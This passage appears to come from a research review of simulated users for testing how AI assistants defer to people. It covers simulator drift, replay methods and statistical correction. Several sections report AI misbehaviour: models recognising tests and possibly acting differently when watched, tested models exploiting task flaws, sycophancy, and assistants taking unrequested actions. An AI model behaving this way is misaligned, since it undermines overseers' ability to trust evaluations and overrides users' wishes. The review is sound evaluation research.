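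Actions were harder to predict than opinions. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 in the human data, but 0.39 in the simulated data. The simulated correlation rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from a theory that links values to behaviour. The models seem to exaggerate how closely people's actions follow their opinions. In a deference experiment, a simulated user worried about a deletion might consistently refuse it, while a worried person might approve it anyway.

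### When the change alters the user

A change in the assistant can also cause the user drift described earlier. Lin and colleagues measure it by comparing simulated users' answers about a fixed trait Z in the two conditions:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L)|.

As before, L is the user's description in the prompt and A is the assistant. The sum runs over the possible answers. Suppose that 70% of simulated users say they have worked with computers when the assistant asks technical questions, and 50% say so when it asks plain ones. The distance is then ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Even without drift, the distance is rarely exactly zero in small samples, so the experimenter must allow for chance here too.

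Lin and colleagues tried this on assistants that recommended books and films. One version of the assistant praised the item and the other criticized it, and the simulated user then said how likely they were to read or watch it. To reduce drift, the researchers asked each simulated user about a further trait in both conditions, picked one of the answers at random and added it to both prompts, then repeated this with more traits. The estimated effect of the assistant changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimate.

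In a survey experiment, less relevant traits (region, income, education and marital status) at first made drift worse for several models. For a deference experiment, the user's patience and technical experience would be better traits to specify than age or income. Lin and colleagues did not check the settled effects against people, so their method makes the comparison between conditions fairer but does not show that the result is true of people.

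Kirk and colleagues studied both real and simulated users, and found opposite effects. When a real user became more flattering or agreeable, the assistant tended to be more sycophantic in its next message, but when a simulated user did, the assistant tended to be slightly less sycophantic. An experimenter studying whether an assistant keeps its own judgement with an agreeable user would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the simulation. The simulated users were more sycophantic to begin with, averaging 3.4 on a 10-point scale compared with 1.2 for people, so the assistants may respond differently to mild and heavy flattery.

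The most favourable evidence on assistants comes from *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used simulated participants to repeat ten published studies of people and assistants. Some of these studies examined when an assistant should interrupt or offer help unprompted, which is close to the question of when it should ask. Xuan and colleagues report reproducing the core conclusions of the original studies, but this is a loose test. Many of the original studies had not released full records, so Xuan and colleagues compared their results with the published descriptions. The language model may also have been trained on those publications. Predicting the result of an unpublished study would be a harder test.

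### Do assistants recognize simulated users?

An assistant might behave differently if it notices that its user is a language model. For example, it might suspect a test and ask for permission more carefully than it would with a person. There is little direct evidence on this, but there is evidence that simulated users give cues that they are not people and that models often recognize tests.

Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate descriptions of real and simulated users' behaviour. It was right at least 94% of the time for each of 20 simulators, but it had learned from labelled examples, which an assistant doesn't have during a conversation. Some newer simulators are also harder for people to identify. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators judged 64 conversations and were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. They judged the full simulator to be a real user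 72% of the time, compared with 75% for real users. The study had only 16 conversations of each kind, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and a language model may detect patterns that annotators don't.

In work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, Anthropic distinguishes cues from the task, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information, from cues from an unrealistic environment. A better simulator could remove an environmental cue such as an oddly polite user. But a request that puts irreplaceable files at risk is part of the task, and would look just as suspicious coming from a person.

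One remedy is to simulate less. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests that replay the beginning of a real conversation and let a new model write the next reply. In these tests, models suspected they were being tested about as rarely as they do in ordinary use. This method would work well for studying a single decision to ask the user or act, but it can't show what happens afterwards, because the real user never answered the new model's question.

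Recognising that a conversation is simulated doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied automated audits, in which one language model simulates the user and the environment to test whether another misbehaves. They gave the auditing model real system prompts, software tools and code. This raised the share of comparisons in which a judge found the audit more realistic than a real conversation from 4.6% to 32.8%, but it did not significantly change how often the tested models exploited flaws in their tasks.

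That result is only mildly reassuring. *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* shows that the measure depends on the order of the conversations, which shifted one judge's average by 30 to 43 percentage points. The audits were also still easy to recognize, so models might behave differently once the audits become convincing. A model that cheats equally often in both settings might still ask for approval more often when it suspects a test.

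An assistant can also treat simulated users differently without recognizing them as simulated. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the same assistants were more sycophantic, more specific and more opinionated with simulated users than with people. The largest difference, 1.25 points on a 10-point scale, was in how opinionated they were. Kirk and colleagues attribute part of this to what the simulated users talked about and how they wrote. They call it an observation effect and point out that it requires no deception by the assistant.

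An experimenter could separate style from content by taking real conversations that stop just before the assistant has to choose between asking the user and acting. A language model would rewrite the user's messages in its own style without adding or removing information. If the assistant asked more or less often after the rewritten messages than after the originals, the user's style alone would be changing its deference. The experimenter would need a further test to find out whether the assistant had also recognized that the user was simulated.

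### Which studies measured deference

None of these studies compares how often an assistant asks, waits or accepts correction when it works on the same tasks with people and with simulated users, though several measure something related.

| Study | Main outcome | Closest it comes to deference |
|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues | Task success | Actions the task did not call for |
| Dou and colleagues | Ratings and correct answers | – |
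| Kirk and colleagues | Preference among assistants | Sycophancy towards the user |
| Suh and colleagues | Preference between replies | – |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Helpfulness and effort saved | Learning from players' corrections |
| Li and Ji | Effects of climate messages | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Drift between conditions, without a human comparison | – |
| Xuan and colleagues | Conclusions of earlier studies | Reactions to interruptions and unprompted help |
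| Huang | Users' pushback | The user's side of correction |

The AssistanceZero study comes closest to showing an assistant that accepts correction from real people. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant often removed the other wrong blocks too, which impressed participants. But their comments don't show how often the assistant misread a correction, or whether it responded to people as reliably as to the simulated human.

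Task success on τ-bench can't show whether an assistant defers to simulated users as it does to people, because the scorer doesn't check for permission. Seshadri and colleagues' breakdown of errors suggests that success rates could hide a difference. GPT-4o took actions beyond those the task required in 5.6% of conversations with the simulated user, compared with 7.6% to 13.3% across the human groups. Participants may have requested some of the extra actions by mistake, and the assistant may have guessed at others when it should have checked. Marking whether the assistant had permission for each action in those conversations would turn an existing study of task success into a small study of deference.

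## Building simulated users from human records, and checking them

Researchers have tried to make simulated users behave more like people by rewriting the simulator's prompt, training the simulator on real users' messages, teaching it to hold back information, and building simulations of individual users from recordings of their work. Every method has fixed some faults and left or created others, so experimenters still need to check their results against people.

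### Rewriting the prompt

The easiest fix is to describe real users' behavior in the simulator's prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini after comparing people and simulators on τ-bench. In a persona prompt, they told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. They ran this prompt and the standard one on the same 50 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant.

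| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a polite expression | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns with hedging | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns with emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

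The simulator became less polite and front-loaded less, as intended. It also hedged twice as often as people and showed less emotion, although the prompt had asked for more. Its overall index fell by 6.3 points.

Well over half of that fall came from the error-reaction score, which exaggerates small changes in rare behaviour. A drop in emotional turns from 1.3% to 0.7% is enough to lower similarity on that measure from 100 to 70. The calibration error is harder to dismiss because the assistant's success rates with simulated users moved further from its success rates with people, though with only 50 tasks, much of that change could be due to chance.

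This prompt would make a deference experiment hard to interpret. When the simulated user gives less information up front, the assistant has more to ask about, and when the user also hedges more, the assistant may ask to confirm things that real customers are sure of. If the assistant asked more questions, the experimenter couldn't tell which change caused it.

Zhou and colleagues tested one prompt on one model and don't conclude that prompting can't work, but other attempts at prompting have also fallen short. Huang's instruction to use only what the user had shown fixed only part of the simulator's pushback. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that fine-tuning kept a classifier from detecting their simulator, which no prompt could do.

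### Training on real users' messages

Naous and colleagues trained their simulator, UserLM, on about 344,000 WildChat conversations, each with a short summary of what the user wanted. A conversation with K user messages supplies K + 1 training examples, one for each message and one for the decision to stop. They got better predictions when they started from a base model rather than one already trained as an assistant.

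They compared UserLM with GPT-4o playing the user. A dash means that they had no human figure.

| Test | People | GPT-4o | UserLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 94% | 74% | 95% |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary | 1.7% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| Stopping when the real user did (F1, out of 100) | – | 1 | 64 |
| A detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 90% | 3% | 80% |
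| Staying in the user's role | – | 39% | 94% |
| Keeping to its request | – | 71% | 95% |

In the last test, the assistant says it is unsure of the answer and offers to help with something else. This test is the most relevant to deference, because a simulated user who gives in too easily seems to approve when the assistant oversteps. GPT-4o abandoned its original request in 29% of trials and UserLM in 5%. The rate for people is unknown, but some would accept the offer, so UserLM may accept too rarely.

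Naous and colleagues then used both simulators to test a GPT-4o assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks, with ten conversations per task for UserLM. The assistant scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM. They interpret the lower score as a better estimate of how the assistant would do with real users, but no people attempted the tasks, and the drop has other possible causes. UserLM's messages included only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. They also added requirements that were not in the task much more often (43.8% against 1.1%), such as a particular name for a function or a ban on the built-in "min" and "max". Naous and colleagues had to add rules to filter UserLM's output in this experiment, because such a small model produces some noise.

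Real users also add demands as they go, so this behaviour may be realistic, but the scorer doesn't account for these added demands. If the simulated user bans a function that the hidden goal θ doesn't mention, complying makes the assistant's task harder, while ignoring the ban loses it no marks. The experiment would then favour assistants that disregard the user.

UserLM also has trouble with detailed instructions. On τ-bench, it scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator, and it sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Its 94% score for staying in role came from short exchanges about quiz questions. A τ-bench customer has to keep track of many facts and conditions, while UserLM was trained on brief, vague summaries.

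UserLM does better in open-ended conversation. On writing tasks, Mehri and colleagues found that it behaved more like real users than any of the other 23 simulators did, with a divergence of 0.411 compared with 0.466 for the runner-up. They advise caution because their test conversations and UserLM's training data both came from WildChat. Suh and colleagues also used writing tasks in their study, where people preferred the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator. Fine-tuning therefore looks most useful when users' goals are loose and least useful when the experimenter needs the simulated user to hold an exact goal.

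### Making the assistant earn information

A role-playing simulator usually answers any reasonable question, so an assistant can do well just by asking many questions. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a simulator whose answers depend on how the assistant has treated the user. It was designed to test chatbots that offer emotional companionship.

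Each simulated user has a list of things they might say, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. Five "gates", numbered here from 0 to 4, control how much they may reveal. Gates 0 and 1 allow only surface facts, gates 2 and 3 also allow feelings, and gate 4 allows everything. The user may still withhold anything a gate allows. The assistant reaches gate 2 by accurately naming what the user feels, gate 3 by keeping this up for at least two exchanges, and gate 4 by then responding well to a disclosed feeling. If the assistant judges or lectures the user, it falls back one gate, and the user becomes guarded about what they were about to say.

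One rule is hard to believe as a description of people. A bland reply sends the assistant from gate 4 back to gate 1, while a lecture sends it back only one gate. Liu and colleagues present the gates as a specification for a simulator, not a theory of how people open up.

They wrote synthetic conversations that follow these rules and trained simulators on them, on real conversations, or on both. To test a simulator, they paired it with a considerate assistant and with one that raised subjects the user was sensitive about. The score is the share of simulated users who went beyond surface facts only with the considerate assistant, minus the share who did so only with the other assistant. In English, an untrained model scored 0.14 and a trained one scored 0.68.

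In a comparison using Chinese data, the simulator scored 0.61 when trained on synthetic conversations alone, 0.52 with both kinds, and 0.08 with real conversations alone. Raters judged the companion's behaviour to be good in only 2.28% of the real conversations, so these contained few examples of users opening up to a good companion. Records of coding sessions could have a similar gap. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns in SWE-chat, so those sessions would give a simulator few examples of how developers answer questions.

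Liu and colleagues also checked the gates against 999 real conversations. People tended to reveal deeper material after a gate had opened, but the gates did not reliably predict how much a person would reveal in the end. The regression coefficient was 0.49 when a language-model judge rated the user and the companion together. It fell to 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero, when separate calls to the judge rated each side, so most of the apparent link came from rating them together.

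The gates affected how the assistants ranked. Removing the gate information from the training data moved at least one of 12 assistants by three places, while rerunning the same simulator with a new random seed moved none by more than one. The ranking from the simulator that Liu and colleagues released had a correlation of 0.993 with a published one. The published ranking also came from a simulated user, so the agreement is not evidence that people would rank the assistants the same way.

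An experimenter could adapt the idea to practical tasks. A simulated shopper might mention a budget only after the assistant has made a sensible first suggestion, or stop answering once the assistant repeats a question. The share of simulated users who answer clearly would then depend on how well the assistant asks. The experimenter would have to set the thresholds from human conversations. Liu and colleagues propose designs for uses outside companionship but have not tested them.

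### Replaying recorded sessions

A recording shows what one real person wanted, but the experimenter can't simply send the same messages to a new assistant. If a developer complained that the old assistant committed code too early, the complaint makes no sense if the new assistant waited. SWE-Together, the benchmark built from developers' sessions, handles this by choosing when to send each recorded message. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) instead try to reconstruct why the developer sent each message.

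Language models read the session and list the developer's intents, which are the outcomes or pieces of information they wanted. Each intent has criteria for accepting the work. It may also have conditions that led the developer to raise it, such as a failing test. During a replay, every intent is in one of five states:

- **Blocked:** its conditions have not yet occurred.
- **Open:** the simulated user can now raise it.
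- **Raised:** the simulated user has raised it.
- **Dropped:** it no longer applies.
- **Abandoned:** the assistant has stopped making progress, and the simulated user has given up.

After each assistant turn, a language model checks the criteria and conditions, updates the states and writes the next message in the developer's style. The simulated user therefore objects to an early commit only if the new assistant makes one. The conditions also let some wishes appear partway through the session, which a fixed goal in a prompt doesn't allow.

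Kim and colleagues tested this on 89 sessions, each with at least one action the developer had objected to. They compared it with SWE-Together and two simpler simulators: SWE-Interact, which plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time, and a goal-prompted simulator, which receives the full list.

The replication test gives each simulator the real conversation up to some point and has a language model rate how closely its next messages match the developer's. The robustness test repeats this after rewording the conversation and merging some of the developer's messages. The adaptation test uses two new assistants, one told to repeat the actions that the developer had objected to and one told to avoid them. If the simulated user reacts as the developer did, the second assistant should do better. Kim and colleagues score each replay as

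score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1).

| Simulator | Replication (0–100) | Robustness (0–100) | Win rate of the assistant that avoids the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1% |
| SWE-Interact | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3% |

With SWE-WhatIf, the assistant that avoided the actions won on 52 tasks, lost on 23 and tied on 14. With the other three simulators, its win rate did not differ significantly from 50%. An experimenter using those simulators could have missed the benefit of not annoying the user.

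The adaptation test covers only mistakes that the developer had already objected to, so it doesn't show how well SWE-WhatIf handles new mistakes. Nobody knows what win rate the developers themselves would have produced. The score is also a poor measure of deference because it counts every message from the user equally, so an assistant loses as much for asking a useful question as for provoking a complaint.

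Kim and colleagues then had a language model look for four kinds of error in 178 replays per simulator. The table gives the share of replays with at least one error of each kind.

| Simulator | Asked for something too early | Asked for extra work | Let the assistant continue where the developer had stepped in | Left out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
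| SWE-Interact | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

The goal-prompted simulator tended to state everything the user wanted in its first few turns, which left both assistants with little to find out. In SWE-Together, none of the simulator's scripted messages fitted when the new assistant departed from the recorded session, so the simulator usually accepted the work or told the assistant to carry on. That would make it a poor choice for testing whether users catch an assistant's mistakes, even though annotators couldn't reliably tell its conversations from real ones.

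SWE-WhatIf treats anything the developer didn't object to as accepted. People often overlook faults, so the simulated user may approve something the developer never noticed. The simulated user also doesn't react to actions for which the recording has no relevant evidence. If the old assistant never deleted a file, the simulated user may have no reason to object when a new assistant deletes one, unless the deletion breaks one of the recorded criteria.

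Kim and colleagues also asked 16 people to judge simulators built from their own sessions. The participants marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Three said the simulator kept insisting on something they would have let go. Participants are better judges of their own simulators than strangers are, though they may not know exactly how they would react to an assistant they haven't used.

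SWE-WhatIf's ranking of five models had a correlation of 0.80 with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. SWE-Together's ranking had a correlation of 0.60. Five models form only ten pairs, and the difference between the correlations means that SWE-WhatIf's ranking agreed with Agent Arena on one more pair than SWE-Together's did.

### Several simulators and a range of error rates

Every kind of simulator has known faults, so an experimenter can run the same test with several and see whether the conclusion changes. The simulators should be built in different ways, for example one role-playing, one fine-tuned and one based on recordings. Mehri and colleagues found that a mix of two simulators with complementary behaviour was closer to real users than either was alone.

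Simulators that agree may still share an error. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries and compared their answers with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors.

About two-thirds of this shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Disagreement among the models was therefore a better sign of a bad estimate for differences between countries than for the level in one country. When a bad estimate was paired with a good one, disagreement was higher for the bad one 87% of the time for differences and 71% of the time for levels.

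Even so, disagreement caught only some of the errors. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as wrong if it was off by more than ten percentage points. Of the estimated differences with a clear verdict, 63.7% were wrong. When the fifth with the most disagreement were set aside, 54.8% of the rest were still wrong. These were differences in survey answers between countries, not differences between assistants. In a deference experiment, a shared error cancels only if it is equally large with both assistants. Front-loading doesn't meet that condition, because it gives more help to an assistant that can't ask questions than to one that can.

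Varying how often the simulated user answers wrongly tests a different weakness. A fixed rule can reverse some of the user's decisions, with separate rates for wrong refusals and wrong approvals. In the earlier worked example, acting at once was worth 0.1 and deferring to a user who makes no mistakes was worth 0.3. The table gives the value of deferring when users do make mistakes.

| | No wrong approvals | 20% of bad actions approved | 40% of bad actions approved |
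|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong refusals | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 10% of good actions refused | 0.23 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| 20% of good actions refused | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.08 |

Deferring beats acting in five of the nine cases. The table shows how unreliable users would have to be to reverse the result, so it is useful even if the experimenter doesn't yet know the human error rates. A small human study can then estimate which case applies. Random reversals probably affect different actions from the ones people get wrong, so the table measures how fragile a result is but doesn't predict what people will do.

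### Adding a human subset

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare assistants broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. The experimenter should report whether the ranking of assistants and the main conclusions stay the same with human users. This check should exclude any human conversations used to improve the simulator.

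Checking a simulator across a range of task difficulty is important because its error can change direction. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the simulated user understated success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately hard ones. An experimenter who checked only the hardest tasks would adjust every score upwards, including those that were already too high.

A correction from one kind of task may not suit another. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each survey question in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five, which reduced the average error from 0.194 to 0.129. Subtracting errors measured on unrelated questions raised the average error to about 0.246. By the same reasoning, an experimenter shouldn't use a correction from shop tasks to adjust results from airline tasks.

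### Combining human and simulated trials

Suppose an assistant succeeds in 80% of 1,000 trials with simulated users. People and simulated users then attempt another 100 tasks drawn at random from the same pool. The assistant succeeds on 62% of these with people and 78% with simulated users. Its success rate on the shared tasks is 16 percentage points higher with simulated users, so the corrected estimate for people is 80 − 16 = 64%.

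This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for combining a few reliable measurements with many machine predictions. Let Y be 1 if the assistant succeeds with a person and 0 if it fails, and let f be the same for a simulated user. With N simulated-only trials and n shared tasks, the estimate is

mean of f over the N trials − mean of (f − Y) over the n tasks = 0.80 − (0.78 − 0.62) = 0.64.

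The second term measures the simulator's error, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is inaccurate. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the same correction to survey answers from language models.

The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't necessarily make the result much more precise than the human trials alone. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

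SE = √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N).

The first term depends on whether people and simulated users succeed on the *same* tasks. If ρ is the correlation between f and Y across the shared tasks, then

Var(f − Y) = 0.172 + 0.236 − 2ρ × 0.414 × 0.485.

The first two numbers are the variances of f and Y, and the last two are their standard deviations. At ρ = 0.6, the variance is 0.166 and the standard error is √(0.166/100 + 0.16/1,000), or 4.3 percentage points, compared with 4.9 points for the 100 human trials alone. If the correlation is below about 0.47, the corrected estimate is less precise than the human trials alone.

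Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid that loss by giving the simulated trials a weight λ:

estimate = 0.62 + λ × (0.80 − 0.78).

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 leaves the simulators out. The best weight is Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)), which is about 0.64 when ρ is 0.6 and gives an estimate of 63.3%. With enough data, the weighted estimate is at least as precise as the one from human trials alone, but with 100 shared tasks the weight is uncertain.

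| Correlation between people and simulators | Standard error, original correction | Standard error, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.3 | 5.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 0.6 | 4.3 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.68 (highest possible here) | 3.9 points | 3.7 points |

The correlation can't exceed about 0.68 in this example, because the assistant succeeds with simulated users on at least 16 tasks that it fails with people. At a correlation of 0.6, the original correction is as precise as about 130 human trials alone, so the 1,100 simulated conversations save the experimenter about 30 human ones. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid for maths tutoring, the experimenter would spend about $100 to save $160.

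A correlation of 0.6 may also be too high, because GPT-4o's result on a τ-bench task often changed between trials even with the same simulator. Running several simulated conversations per task and using the average as f would remove some of this noise. Averaging wouldn't help if the tasks that were difficult for the simulator differed from those that were difficult for people.

Without the correction, the experimenter would report a success rate of 80% with a 95% interval of about 78% to 82%. The corrected interval runs from about 56% to 72%. More simulated trials would narrow the uncorrected interval without bringing it closer to the true success rate.

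The method assumes that the shared tasks represent the whole pool. An experimenter who deliberately oversamples hard tasks should correct the easy and hard groups separately, then weight each by its share of the pool. The experimenter also can't correct the simulator with the same human trials used to build it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use all the human data when they are too scarce to set some aside. The experimenter splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, measures its error on the one left out, and repeats this for each part.

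To study deference, the experimenter would correct the difference between two conditions. Suppose letting the assistant ask questions raises success by 10 percentage points in the large simulated test. On the shared tasks, the increase is 12 points with simulated users and 5 with people. The corrected benefit is 10 − (12 − 5) = 3 points. If different people take part in each condition, and each corrected success rate has a standard error of 4.3 points, the difference has a standard error of about 6. A hundred human trials per condition could be enough to detect a badly inflated benefit, but distinguishing a 3-point benefit from zero would take roughly 16 times as many trials, both human and simulated.
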